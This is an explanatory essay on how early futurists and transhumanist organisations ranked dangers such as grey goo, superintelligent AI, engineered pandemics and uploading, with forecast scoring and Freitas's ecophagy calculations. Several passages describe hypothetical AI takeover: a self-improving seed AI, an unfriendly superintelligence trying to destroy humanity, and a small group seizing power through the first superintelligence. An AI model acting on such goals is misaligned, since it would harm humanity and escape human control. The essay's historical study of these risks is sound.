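# How early futurists ranked technological dangers, and what happened

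## Who were the early futurists, and what did they expect?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In the 1990s and 2000s, a small network of transhumanists and other futurists tried to work out which coming technologies could destroy humanity. Many of them ranked molecular nanotechnology as the greatest danger, followed in varying order by artificial intelligence, engineered disease and the copying of minds into computers. They worked through five organisations, with many of the same people involved in each.

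### From Foresight to Oxford

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility of building things molecule by molecule. *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler, was the first book-length account of the idea, according to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Bostrom, a philosopher, was a leading member of the network, so his history is an insider's. Drexler worked out what the technology might do to the world, for good and ill. He and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for it. Its first conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, drew 150 invited participants from places like IBM, MIT and Bell Labs, according to the institute's *1989: The Conference That Started a Field*. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle spoke there about how to control machines that copy themselves.

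The Extropians were more exuberant. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* puts the first print run at 50 copies. The Extropy Institute followed, in 1992 according to Bostrom, or in 1990 according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The group's e-mail list mattered most. It opened in 1991 and became the place where the network argued.

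Most Extropians expected the future to be wonderful. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists life extension, smart drugs, machine intelligence, artificial wombs and how to abolish income tax among the topics the group and its magazine covered. It does not list danger. The people who ranked these technologies as threats mostly wanted to have them, which matters when reading the group's warnings. Someone who expects molecular machines to cure ageing within a few decades will probably expect them to become dangerous in that time too.

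Bostrom wanted transhumanism to be more respectable. In February 1998, while at the London School of Economics, he used the Extropians list to announce a World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the philosopher David Pearce to make transhumanism an academic discipline. In its mission statement, included in Bostrom (1998), *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, the association promised to raise awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies.

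Eliezer Yudkowsky cared most about technology that could produce greater intelligence. *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which he posted to the Extropians list in November 1996, urged an admirer of nanotechnology to look past material abundance to the "far more powerful" prospect of enhancing intelligence. Three years later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the list how the Extropy and Foresight Institutes had started, including how many founders they had, who funded them and what the volunteers did. He added that readers could guess why he wanted to know. In July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated long-term purpose in 2001 was to build the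 first greater-than-human AI, according to the Foresight Institute's notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, although people now associate the Singularity Institute with warnings about AI.

The last of the five was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and ran until it closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had talked about AI risk for years, but AI became a major research focus only around 2010 and 2011.

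| Person | Foresight Institute | Extropians | World Transhumanist Association | Singularity Institute | Future of Humanity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | co-founder | | | | senior research fellow |
| Max More | | co-founder | contributed to its FAQ | | |
| Nick Bostrom | | posted to the list | co-founder | | founder |
| Anders Sandberg | | list regular | contributed to its FAQ | | researcher |
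| Robin Hanson | | list regular | | | research associate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior Associate (a five-year supporter) | posted to the list | | co-founder | conference speaker, 2008 |

The table omits many smaller ties. Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of AI, wrote the foreword to Drexler's book and gave the keynote at the Extropians' 1995 conference. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists two articles by Merkle and six by J. Storrs Hall, later Foresight's president. Yudkowsky rushed out a paper on self-improving AI in time for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, and the Foresight Institute's history records that the first post on its new blog that month announced the paper. When several of these groups worried about the same danger, their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because their members had read the same books and were often the same people.

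### What they thought was coming

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of products by machines that place atoms or molecular fragments in chosen positions. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes it as something like an automated factory, with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster. "Nanotechnology" alone now usually means the much broader science of materials and devices with very small features. Foresight was already contesting that broader usage in November 1987, after a British trade journal applied the word to any manufacturing at scales of 0.1 to 100 nanometres.

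The central machine in Drexler's scheme was the assembler. It had a rough precedent in living cells, the ribosome, which reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids into a protein. An assembler would also follow instructions, but it would handle many more kinds of molecule and bond them wherever the design required, a few atoms at a time. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), an early attack on what it called the "cult" of nanotechnology, described the proposed device as no more than a few hundred atoms across, with single atoms for gear teeth.

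A machine that can build almost anything can also build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints Drexler's calculation of how quickly such machines could multiply. He assumes a self-copying system of one billion atoms that places one million atoms per second, so it takes 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to make a copy. Because each copy also makes copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. If only the original made copies, it would produce 36 new machines in that time.

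Grey goo is the scenario in which that doubling takes place outdoors, nobody can stop it, and self-copying machines consume the living world, by accident or by design. Drexler pointed out that the machines need not be grey or gooey. He imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat nearly anything, that could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust in days.

Uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer by emulating their brain in detail. Bostrom describes three steps. First, a laboratory scans the brain, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and imaging them with powerful microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and adds a model of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a supercomputer runs the reconstructed network. If it works, someone with the original person's memories and personality wakes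 up in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether this would be the same person.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Drexler wrote of AI systems that could think a million times faster than people, completing a year of thought in about half a minute, though speed alone would not make them superintelligent. The argument that a superintelligence might appear suddenly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all such tasks would design a better machine, which would design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

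Yudkowsky proposed starting an intelligence explosion with a "seed AI", a modest program able to understand its own source code. It would find an improvement and rewrite itself, and each new version would do the same until the program far exceeded its programmers in intelligence.

The network used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a Singularity likely, while others expected that AI would never bring very sudden change.

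*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "existential risk" for any risk that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. A war that killed a billion people would be horrific, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Grey goo would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one.

### Five claims in one forecast

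A forecast about a dangerous technology usually makes five claims: that the technology is feasible, that it will arrive by some date, that it will arrive before or after its rivals, that engineers will build it by a certain route, and that it will do a certain harm. A forecast can be right about some of these and wrong about others, so each claim needs its own score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone wrote in 1990: "By 2000, before most of the world's people own a mobile phone, engineers will build small pilotless aircraft that can hunt down a single soldier. The aircraft will flap their wings like birds, and armies will use them to kill."

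| Claim | What the invented forecast holds | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Engineers can build such aircraft | They did | Pass |
| Date | By 2000 | Armies began using them in the 2010s | Fail |
| Order of arrival | Before mobile phones become common | Mobile phones came first | Fail |
| Route | Flapping wings | Propellers and rotors | Fail |
| Harm | Armies kill soldiers with them | They do | Pass |

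Three of the forecast's five claims failed, but it still contained a correct warning. A general who discarded it in 2001, because the date had passed and nobody had built a mechanical bird, would have missed that warning. Which claims matter depends on what the forecast is for. Order of arrival matters a great deal to someone choosing which danger to work on first, but very little to someone asking whether a weapon will ever exist.

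The claim that a technology is feasible can remain unsettled long after its predicted date has proved wrong, because one working example would prove the claim but the lack of one proves little. A predicted order can fail early, as soon as one technology exists and its supposed forerunner doesn't, whatever the dates were. Predictions of harm are hard to judge because nobody can test them until the technology exists, and a danger that people averted because of a warning can look exactly like one that never existed.

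In 1986, Drexler wrote that assemblers "definitely are feasible". He expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and 2036, so as of December 2026 his outer date is still about ten years away. He was less definite about the order in which technologies would arrive. He thought automated engineering software would speed up work on assemblers, and he treated thinking machines as a separate threat. He expected engineers to begin with designed proteins and use them to build tougher machines. The dangers he feared were runaway replicators, or conquest and oppression by whichever state developed the technology first.

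### Gaps in the evidence

The Extropians' early arguments are largely lost. Their mailing list began as a service for paying members, who were not allowed to pass messages on, and nobody archived the first years. When a veteran of the list explained this in June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, only partly in jest. The public archive begins in 1996 and holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people, but it misses the years when the group's opinions were forming. An idea that first appears there in 1997 may already have been familiar to subscribers.

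The surviving record also overrepresents a few people. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Hanson wrote constantly and later became well known, so readers kept finding and quoting them. Someone who posted a better forecast in 1998 but wrote only twice is mostly forgotten. Participants also wrote the standard histories, and Sandberg warns that his own "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The opinions of these four are therefore not a reliable guide to what the membership as a whole believed.

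The warnings are also often vague, with typical dates like "within a few decades", and many have no date or probability. A forecast that something might happen someday cannot be proven wrong. Any number assigned to it afterwards reflects the scorer's judgment more than the forecaster's, so the fair score for such a claim is usually "open".

Extinction forecasts are hard to judge fairly, and better archives would not fix this. Suppose a hundred planets each faced a danger with a one-in-two chance of killing everyone by a certain year, and a forecaster on each planet gave those odds. On about fifty planets, everyone would die and nobody would be left to credit the forecaster. On the rest, people would conclude that the forecaster was a crank, even though every forecaster had the odds right. Survivors can score an extinction forecast as failed once its date has passed, or leave it open, but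 they can never score it as correct. They can still check whether the predicted technologies arrived, when, in what order and by what route, and whether they did lesser harm along the way.

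## Which dangers did they rank highest?

Only a few of the network's rankings survive in their authors' own words. The clearest, from 1999 to 2008, appear in messages to the Extropians list, a magazine essay, a philosophy paper, a popular book and one poll. Some authors ranked dangers by likelihood, while others cared more about which would arrive soonest or be hardest to stop, and these criteria produce different orders.

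### The Extropians' guessing game, January 1999

In early January 1999, a member of the Extropians list invited the others to guess how the next few major technologies would turn out. He thought it might be fun "in the midst of millennium fever", and he asked for no dates or predictions. The replies are quick guesses made for fun, so they deserve less weight than considered estimates.

Yudkowsky (1999), who wrote *Major Technologies* at 19, gave dates for his predictions and expected three technologies to matter. Collaborative filtering, software that recommends things to one person because similar people liked them, would strain society. At about the same time, "neurohackers" would begin altering their own brains, and religious riots and government bans would follow. Nanotechnology could arrive at any point, and its first uses would be purely destructive. He thought researchers at the Foresight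 Institute, or at Zyvex, a company trying to build an assembler, would naively publish what they knew, and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo.

He concluded that the best hope was a seed AI, which he wanted to build before nanotechnology arrived. He considered the "most probable kill" to be grey goo, or a nuclear war set off by the threat of nanotechnology. He expected humanity's fate to be settled by about 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

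Those dates cover the Singularity as well as extinction, so Yudkowsky was not predicting grey goo by 2025. The middle date has passed without any grey goo, and the last is more than thirteen years away. He gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how far ahead of other dangers he ranked grey goo. He did not list AI among the possible causes of extinction.

Billy Brown, another regular on the list, objected that the Foresight people took grey goo seriously and that nuclear weapons could not end civilisation. He thought a nuclear war would at worst set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, and that the Singularity would still come. Yudkowsky replied that military nanotechnology would defeat any defence, and he doubted that the survivors of a nuclear war would handle nanotechnology better the second time.

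Three days later Brown posted four scenarios of his own. They depend heavily on "automated engineering", software that can design complicated machines with little human help. People on the list called a superintelligence a "Power".

| Brown's scenario | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI transcendence | People can build a sentient AI able to keep improving itself, and they do it before enhanced humans become a major factor | The AI becomes a Power and decides the fate of humanity |
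| Nanotech doomsday | Automated engineering is much easier than nanotechnology and arrives much sooner | The first nanotechnology overturns society at once; chaos and war probably follow, perhaps with no survivors |
| Hard takeoff | Automated engineering and nanotechnology are about equally difficult and develop together | Almost every technology starts improving as fast as computers do, and the first Powers arise within a decade |
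| Soft takeoff | Automated engineering is harder than nanotechnology, or nanotechnology comes before fast computers | Nanotechnology takes decades to mature, and people have time to get used to it |

Brown thought the hard takeoff was the most likely scenario, followed by AI transcendence. He considered the nanotech doomsday less likely, but added that if grey goo turned out to be really easy to make, only an AI could save anyone from it. His scenarios are mostly claims about the order in which technologies arrive. The same assembler brings ruin if a stockpile of advanced designs already exists, but a long adjustment if the designs come later.

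Brown made the side bet because he expected computers as powerful as a human brain to exist several years before anyone wrote a program as clever as a person. He thought the first self-improving AI would therefore have plenty of spare hardware and could become superintelligent within days. He was less sure of the conditions for a nanotech takeover. Later on the day he posted his scenarios, he explained that for the first group to build an assembler to leave everyone else behind, it would need very fast computers and finished designs for advanced devices that nobody could yet build. He thought these conditions were contradictory, because people would need simpler nanotechnology to make computers that fast.

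Anders Sandberg was calmer about these dangers. His picks for the next fifty years were nanotechnology (which he expected to merge with biotechnology), the science of the brain, and a theory of complex systems. He forgot computers until Brown's message reminded him the next day. Sandberg then wrote "DOH!" and added that information technology could transform the world even without a superintelligent AI. Unlike Brown, who expected one AI to emerge, he expected many, in companies, universities and government projects around the world.

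Sandberg thought nanotechnology would "simply emerge" and that people would argue mainly about who owned it. He argued that a takeover was unlikely because whoever paid for the first assembler would want a return on the investment, and rivals would catch up faster once they knew it could be done. He asked whether the board of directors of 3M would decide to conquer the world. He thought the transition might even happen quietly, around 2020, as ordinary computer chips kept shrinking.

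Sandberg worried about grey goo designed to do damage, and he doubted that accidental goo would be unstoppable. Factories could build the defensive machines, so these would not need to carry equipment for copying themselves, and they might only need to gum up the attackers' surfaces. He admitted that a huge and varied mass of goo would be hard to stop, so defenders would have to catch outbreaks while they were small.

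Others doubted that AI or nanotechnology would soon be dangerous. Hal Finney, a programmer, said that nuclear fusion, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s. He expected nanotechnology and AI to remain that far off and biotechnology to provide the surprise. He also reported that players of an online prediction game then expected nanotechnology in the early 2020s. Moss, who had started the guessing game, argued in *Major Technologies* (1999) that people would shape AI to serve them, much as they had bred domestic animals. He put the chance of an AI "going out of control" at practically nothing, and expected complexity to hold nanotechnology back for a long time. But he also wrote that a general superintelligence built in a laboratory would replace humanity.

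The argument over grey goo went on for several more days. Max M, a Danish member, suspected that living things were already close to the best possible design. He argued that if a simpler machine could copy itself without limit, nature would probably have produced one. Eugene Leitl thought grey goo would be impossible to contain beyond a certain size, and he called the doubters "really scary".

None of these messages lists an engineered disease among the dangers, and what they say about biotechnology is mostly positive. Finney hoped biotechnology might produce a pill against ageing by 2015, and Brown looked forward to new drugs and "cyberpunk-style" body modification.

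### Bill Joy's three technologies

Engineered disease was more prominent in Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, the *Wired* magazine essay that brought these fears to a wide public. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was not a transhumanist, though he had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because he thought the products of all three could copy themselves, so one machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

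He gave each technology a date but did not rank them by danger. Genetic engineering was already far along, and his main worry was that someone would create a plague, by accident or on purpose. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" within twenty years, or by about 2020. Computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot seemed possible to him by 2030, and he thought it was only a small step from such a robot to robots that made improved copies of themselves. He singled out an arms race over all three technologies as "perhaps the greatest risk."

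Joy had changed his mind about nanotechnology twice. Drexler's work impressed him in the 1980s, but physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and found the dangers greater than he remembered. But progress in molecular electronics was weak evidence for assemblers, since a molecule that can switch a current cannot necessarily build anything, let alone a copy of itself.

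He relied on other people's estimates for the overall odds. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" but added that people had always accused him of optimism. Neither estimate is broken down by technology.

### Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions

Bostrom did rank them, in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He first divided the risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life on Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", some form of advanced civilisation arises but realises only a tiny part of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper" such a civilisation gradually loses what made it worthwhile. His bangs, starting with the one he thought likeliest to cause extinction,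 were:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, such as the release of self-copying machines that eat or poison the biosphere
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent, such as a deadly virus that spreads before it causes symptoms
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
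7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a particle accelerator experiment that destroys the planet
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom tried to rank these dangers "roughly" and offered the order as "a basis for further discussion" more than as a firm claim. He gave no deadline and no probability for any single danger, but he thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

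The third item rests on Bostrom's argument that an advanced civilisation could run so many simulations of its ancestors that most minds like ours would be simulated. He knew some readers would find the item frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless someone had refuted the argument.

A danger's place on the list also depends on how Bostrom divided the dangers into entries. Nanotechnology appears twice, in first and sixth place, because he separated malice from accident. He worried less about accidents, since careful engineers could design machines that couldn't survive or copy themselves in the wild. AI is fourth among the bangs, but a superintelligence with faulty goals is also second among the shrieks. The third shriek is a repressive world government, which Bostrom thought a small group might establish by controlling the first superintelligence. Combining these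 three entries might well put AI higher than fourth.

Bostrom listed uploading first among the shrieks, which is why it is missing from the bangs. He imagined that the first uploads might arrive before human-level AI. An uploaded person could run faster, add hardware and redesign their own mind, which might start an intelligence explosion. If this happened suddenly, one upload might become vastly more intelligent than everybody else and prevent anyone from doing the same. The future would then reflect the preferences of one selfish person. Bostrom thought the shrieks had a "substantial probability", so uploading's absence from the bangs does not mean he considered it safe.

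### Kurzweil's two orders

Joy first became alarmed in 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book to read. In 2005, Kurzweil returned to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in *The Singularity Is Near*. By robotics he mainly meant AI at or above the human level. He saw the three as overlapping revolutions and ranked their dangers by how soon they would arrive. He wrote that a terrorist could already use genetic engineering to make a virus that was deadly, contagious and slow to cause symptoms. He expected that self-copying nanotechnology would not be a threat for "a couple more decades", and that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

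Kurzweil expected each technology to provide a defence against the one before it. Nanotechnology would protect people from engineered viruses, and AI would protect them from hostile nanotechnology. Nothing comes after AI, so the only protection he could suggest against a hostile AI was a more intelligent AI. In a later talk, Kurzweil (2006) called unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge", because people can do very little about a system that is smarter than they are and is trying to destroy them.

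He therefore ranked engineered viruses as the most urgent danger to prepare for in 2005, and AI as the hardest to survive. His practical proposals followed urgency rather than difficulty. He had asked the US Congress for a crash programme to develop rapid treatments for new viruses. For AI, he advised in the 2006 talk that society should hold to openness and democracy, in the hope that its machines would absorb those values, but he conceded that this was not foolproof.

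In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin found it "puzzling" that the book's section on dangers described disasters from genetic engineering and nanotechnology but none from AI. He considered AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons or viruses and wanted governments to regulate it. He also rejected Kurzweil's assurance that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". He replied that people had built nuclear weapons too, and nobody took that as a reason to leave them to the free market.

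### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of a questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The figures below are medians, and the last column shows where each risk stood in December 2026.

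| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | Open |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | Open |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | Million: happened. Rest open |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | Open, unless COVID-19 was engineered |
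| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | Open |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | Open |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | Million: happened, if COVID-19 was natural. Rest open |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | Open |
| Extinction from any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | Open |

Two of these forecasts have effectively come true. The wars in Syria, Ethiopia, Yemen and Ukraine have together killed more than a million people since 2008, which was always very likely. COVID-19 passed a million deaths in 2020, twelve years into a forecast period of more than ninety. But the pandemic question was loosely worded. AIDS was already killing more than a million people a year in 2008, so participants who answered 60% must have been thinking of a new disease.

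A catastrophe could settle any of the open forecasts at any time, but nobody can mark one as "did not happen" until 2100. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people at the conference believed than of how well they could forecast.

The participants' ranking depended heavily on the number of deaths. AI ranked seventh out of eight for killing a million people but tied for first for killing everyone. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill a billion people was the same as the median for extinction, which suggests that the participants expected an AI capable of the first to go on to the second. For natural pandemics, by contrast, the median chance of killing a million people was 1,200 times the median chance of killing everyone.

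Participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction was also higher for nanotech weapons than for all wars combined, even though a war fought with nanotech weapons would count under both. These estimates are consistent only if much of the danger from nanotech weapons came from terrorists or others acting outside a war. More likely, participants answered each question without checking that their answers were consistent.

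Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. The published report does not give the number of respondents. It also leaves out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero.

That last choice could matter a lot. Suppose ten people receive the form and six answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%. The median of those answers is 5%, but if the other four left the question blank because they meant zero, the true median for the group is 1.5%.

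Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of two biases: unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total when a questionnaire splits it into parts, and the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind. The conference talks could have supplied such examples. According to *The End of Humanity*, Reason's dispatch from the event, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism accepted that neither would wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky then spoke about AI, followed by Michael Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing. AI and molecular manufacturing tied for first place in the extinction ranking.

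The questionnaire's long horizon also helped advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines rank high. A few weeks before the conference, Patterson (2008) quoted Bostrom in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* on the catastrophes that ranked high in the near to medium term: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemic disease, despotism and social or economic collapse. Bostrom mentioned advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines separately, as technologies that people might develop later.

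### What changed between 1999 and 2008

The community never had a single ranking in these years, and the surviving rankings are hard to compare because they measure different things. One is a teenager's e-mail about what would probably kill everyone by 2040, and another is a poll about the year 2100. Still, a few changes in the rankings are clear.

Yudkowsky changed the most. In 1999 he had named AI only as the best hope. By the Oxford conference he was warning that an unfriendly AI would kill everyone and that humanity would get one chance to build a friendly one. He still thought a friendly AI would reduce many other risks, so he now saw AI as both the main danger and the main hope.

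Accidental grey goo fell in the rankings. Joy wrote in 2000 that it could follow from "a simple laboratory accident", but Bostrom ranked it five places below deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and the Oxford participants thought nanotech weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotech accident to cause extinction. Nanotech weapons stayed at or near the top throughout. The 1999 messages did not mention engineered disease, but Bostrom ranked it fifth, and the survey participants gave it a 2% chance of causing extinction. The survey did not include uploading.

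The disagreements continued. Treder and Phoenix still expected molecular manufacturing within a couple of decades, and they feared a first strike or a world dictatorship more than runaway goo. Several respondents to the Oxford survey added dangers that the questionnaire had left out, including totalitarian world government and disasters caused by climate change. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI research, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed the technologies first.

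## Why did nanotechnology look like the greatest danger?

The futurists who ranked nanotechnology first relied on a chain of claims. They rarely set out the whole chain in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The laws of physics allow assemblers.
2. An assembler can build another assembler.
3. The number of assemblers can therefore grow exponentially.
4. Weapons made this way are easier to build than defences against them.
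5. A builder needs no rare material or large plant, so nobody can spot the work in advance.
6. Sooner or later, therefore, someone will misuse the technology or a war will break out over it.

### From one machine to a biosphere

Biology supports the first part of the argument. Bacteria are molecular machines that copy themselves, the fastest of them in 15 to 20 minutes, so Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per copy was not outlandish. But bacteria eat only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. They don't show that anyone could build a much tougher machine, out of something like diamond, that could use almost anything as raw material.

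The network relied mainly on Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book of design calculations, for that claim. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the Extropians, later wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in the book was likely to be very wrong. According to Physics World, many other scientists dismissed Drexler's tiny robots as science fiction. Calculations like his can show that a design breaks no known law of physics, but not that anyone will find a way to build it. In 2000, it was reasonable to treat assemblers as possible but unproven.

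The arithmetic of replication is much harder to dispute. Drexler's 69 billion machines after ten hours would together weigh only about as much as a few grains of sand, assuming the billion atoms in each are carbon. The table extends the calculation to later times.

| Time since the first machine | Doublings | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes |
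| 29 hours | 106 | 1.6 trillion tonnes, more than all the carbon in living things |

Half of the destruction in a grey goo outbreak would happen in the last 17 minutes. The idea frightened people who understood exponential growth because an outbreak could go through nearly all of its doublings before it was big enough to notice.

The calculation assumes that every machine always has what it needs, as Drexler acknowledged. In the passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, he imagines the replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and points out that it needs materials, energy and instructions.

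### The limits on growth

Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, was the first detailed attempt to work out what would happen if self-copying machines escaped containment. Freitas, a scientist at Zyvex, the company that Yudkowsky had feared would naively publish too much, calculated how quickly such machines could eat the living world, a process he called "ecophagy".

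He began by ignoring most of the limits. He thought the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. All living things together weigh about 5 trillion tonnes and contain enough carbon for 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines. His formula for growth is M = M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the elapsed time and τ is the copying time. The final mass is about 7 × 10^32 times that of one machine. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the process takes 76 copying times, or a little over two hours.

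He then added the limits one by one. Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance would slow an accident much more than an attack.

Scarce elements would also slow the machines down. Existing designs were 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is 0.2% sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, but even then the two hours would become less than four days.

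Waste heat was the most serious limit on how fast the machines could consume the biosphere. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules. If the machines worked too fast, they would heat the planet until the biomass they were consuming boiled or burned. A planet radiates heat into space in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Freitas could calculate how fast the machines could work without exceeding a given temperature. The table gives the shortest possible time for the final doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of the biosphere.

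| Warming of the Earth's surface | At 100 megajoules per kg | At 10 megajoules per kg | At 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Once the machines reach the temperature limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the heat-limited doublings together take about twice as long as the last one alone. With 19°C of warming and 100 megajoules per kilogram, the limit starts to slow the doubling when there are 50 million tonnes of machines, or 0.001% of the mass of living things. The remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months. Freitas's best-known figure is 20 months, for machines slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C. He concluded that in every scenario he had examined, careful monitoring would detect the machines early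 enough for people to respond.

Hal Finney was grateful for the numbers but did not accept the conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumed goo meant to consume the entire biosphere without anyone noticing. He imagined someone remarking, "Hey, we just lost New York," and being told that the global temperature was still within four degrees of normal.

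He also pointed out that much depended on the figure of 100 megajoules. Freitas himself estimated that the world's plants need only 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas argued that early machines would probably be inefficient, which is plausible, but then his reassurance applies only to early machines. The heat limit is sound physics, but nobody had built such machines, so their efficiency, and therefore how much warning the heat would give, was unknown.

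One of Freitas's own scenarios gave much less warning. He considered airborne machines that build copies of themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. Ignoring the time they would need to spread, he estimated that a single machine could multiply enough to block out the sun in two days. The dimming would go from 1% to complete darkness in only three and a half hours, though he hoped sensitive dust monitors would detect the machines earlier.

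### The active shield

Drexler proposed countering hostile replicators with an "active shield", a standing force of defensive machines spread through the environment like an immune system for the planet. Freitas worked out what such a shield might involve. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of tiny robots from each of a million sites, about one per town, to counter the airborne machines. Together the robots would carry a net with holes less than half a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. A further 10^21 microscopic inspectors would protect plants and animals by visiting each of their cells about once a year.

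He thought the defenders would have three advantages while the attackers were still multiplying. They could build up overwhelming numbers beforehand, they could concentrate on fighting while the attackers also had to copy themselves, and a complicated machine is easier to break than to make. Bostrom disagreed in 2002. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence, so there would probably be a dangerous period when only the weapon existed.

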